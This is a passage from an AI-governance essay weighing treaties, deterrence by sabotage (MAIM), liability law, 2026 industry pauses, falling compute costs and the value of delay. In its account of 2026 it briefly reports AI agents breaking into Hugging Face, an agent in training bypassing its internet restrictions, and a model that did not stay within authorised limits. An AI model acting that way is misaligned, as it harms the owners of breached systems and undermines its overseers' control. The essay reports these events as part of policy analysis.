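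Scher and colleagues say that the political will for all this does not exist. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, secure channels between officials, and advance notice of major training runs.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that will not sign a treaty might still deter each other from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version of this deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals if it keeps control of it, and every state if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the threat that they will do so may be enough to prevent the project (AI Safety Newsletter, *Superintelligence Strategy*).

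Rivals could start with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre only if everything else failed. In this scheme, hacking helps hold developers back because it is used for sabotage rather than tampering.

The threat is believable because leading AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

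MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, which depends on the victim's ability to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two. In a nuclear standoff, suppose that a first strike succeeds with probability π, that a failed one costs the attacker D, and that the attempt costs I in any case. Striking first is then tempting only if the prize is worth more than

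(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to exceed 910 when the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, but only about 12 when the chance is 90 per cent. The paper assumes that nobody could strike back at the first state to control AGI, because it would completely dominate every rival. If so, rivals can act only before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and say that MAIM relies on preventing the project, as the United States has tried to prevent an Iranian bomb.

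Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state loses its project whether it is sabotaged or stops voluntarily, so a determined state might as well try. If success is worth ten units and being sabotaged means losing one, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 91 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can still be useful if it fails to deter, because a state that spends money protecting its project has less left for research, and everybody else can take the protection as a warning. They are right that sabotage can delay a project whose owner ignores the threat, but it may do no more than that. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, may have destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran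 replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

The warning signs are also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja consider fully automated AI research the activity most worth deterring. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, objects that such research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that rivals can agree on earlier warning signs. They add that a threat can work without an exact trigger, since American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. However, a company can automate its research gradually and in private, which is much harder to notice than a power grid failing.

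Better security could make deterrence by sabotage more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be extremely unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This advice conflicts with the need to protect model weights from theft and safety controls from sabotage. Companies could partly resolve the conflict by guarding the model closely while leaving the power supply and cooling exposed, but an intruder who can switch off the cooling may also be able to reach other systems.

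Deterrence applies to a few large projects that rivals can find. It does not stop someone from retraining an open-weight model at home. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it will last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

### Law and liability

Governments can restrain companies in their own territory without an international agreement. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard limits on the computing used to train and run AI, and licences that require developers to prove the most dangerous systems are safe before building them. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superior intelligence would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they took reasonable care. Developers of weaker or more specialised tools would be exempt from strict liability, giving companies a financial reason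 to build those instead.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can expect to lose only $10 billion. Liability would also fail if a disaster killed everybody, since nobody would be left to sue. A law could require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the company beforehand, but no insurer could cover such a sum either. This is a good reason to combine liability with limits and licences, as Aguirre does. Liability can deal with fraud, hacking and accidents that a company can afford to pay for, and the limits are meant to prevent larger disasters.

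Opponents of regulation often say that politicians understand too little about AI to regulate it well. Grace replies that slowing an activity takes much less understanding than improving it, and that clumsy rules unintentionally slow things down every day. American nuclear power is a good example. But clumsy rules might slow the careful companies most, or push work into less visible places. A national law also doesn't bind developers abroad, who can still publish weights that anybody in the country can download.

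### The restraints of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

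Yet companies did pause some work in the summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

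OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this pause covered other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

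These decisions count against the idea that companies always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI postponed a flagship product while it was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But it chose when to stop and could choose when to start again, and its rivals did not wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

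Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A month earlier, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he had stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". One large developer that disagrees is enough to make the others reconsider a slowdown.

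On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Companies were free not to sign, and one that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

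Four days before the accord, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel resembles the early steps that MIRI recommends and might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the agreement placed no limit on what either country could train.

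None of these measures bound anyone who had not agreed to them. Laws can bind developers without their consent, but they have been slow to take effect. The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which would also have applied to its competitors.

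The clearest case of restraining developers without their consent is the American export controls that limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. Smuggling and renting chips abroad have weakened the controls, and the United States imposed them on its rivals while its own companies continued to build AI. They still show that governments can slow determined developers by controlling something they need.

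### The frontier and everyone else

How hard it is to stop developers depends on which ones a government wants to stop. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and almost all of them are in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. An agreement between the two governments would therefore be enough to halt frontier development for a while.

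Stopping everyone for ever is a different task, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3x a year. The table applies it to an ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. It assumes today's chips, working at half their top speed, and MIRI's estimate that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers:

| Years from now | Computing needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on a home computer |
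|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 190 to 640 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 days | 10 months to 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 36 minutes | 1 to 4 days |

A fixed limit would thus become useless within about five years, and a limit lowered to stay effective would cover home computers soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research as well. If the ban on research worked, the figures would stay close to those in the table's first row.

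The table is too pessimistic because the rate depends partly on frontier research, which a pause would interrupt, and because a home computer may lack the memory for a large model however long its owner waits. Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP are also not superintelligent. If a dangerous system needed a thousand times as much computing, it would come within reach a little over six years later at the same rate of decline. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at once.

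A permanent ban would have to become more intrusive with every such invention to remain effective, and nobody has shown that a free society could sustain one. A ban of ten or twenty years is much more plausible, because for most of that time governments would be monitoring chip factories and data centres instead of people's homes.

### What a delay is worth

If limits on AI would eventually fail, their value lies in how long they delay unconstrained AI. In passages that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if the careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. If every powerful developer held back, he argues, that would only postpone the outcome, unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere.

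Grace thinks that even a year or two of delay could matter a great deal. Researchers would have more time to work on safety. Public opinion can change within weeks, as it did at the start of the covid-19 pandemic, and relations between governments change too. People might also use a one-year delay to secure several more years.

The value of a delay depends on the chance that something useful happens during it. Suppose each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a lasting solution, such as a reliable way to control AI or a treaty that both superpowers want to keep. The chance of finding one would then be 2.5 per cent over six months, almost 10 per cent over two years, and 40 per cent over ten years. The 5 per cent is a guess, but the comparison explains why Scher and colleagues want decades and regard a five-year pause as helpful but possibly too short. Even a short delay that will probably fail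 has some value. A 2.5 per cent better chance of avoiding extinction would be worth a large economic sacrifice, though hardly to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely.

Delay also has drawbacks. Patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could help to discover, although Grace expects specialised systems to provide much of that benefit without AGI. Some researchers argue that safety work is most productive when advanced models are available to study, so a developer with a limited lead should delay any pause until then. Grace considers this plausible but unproven. Waiting to pause is also risky, because developers cannot reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model and might pause too late.

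Less obviously, a pause by the leaders alone uses up the head start that now gives defenders time to prepare. If other developers catch up, the next dangerous ability could appear at several companies at once, including some that publish their weights. A delay that includes the followers avoids this problem. That is a reason to prefer limits on chips, which restrict every large developer, to promises that only the most cautious companies will make.
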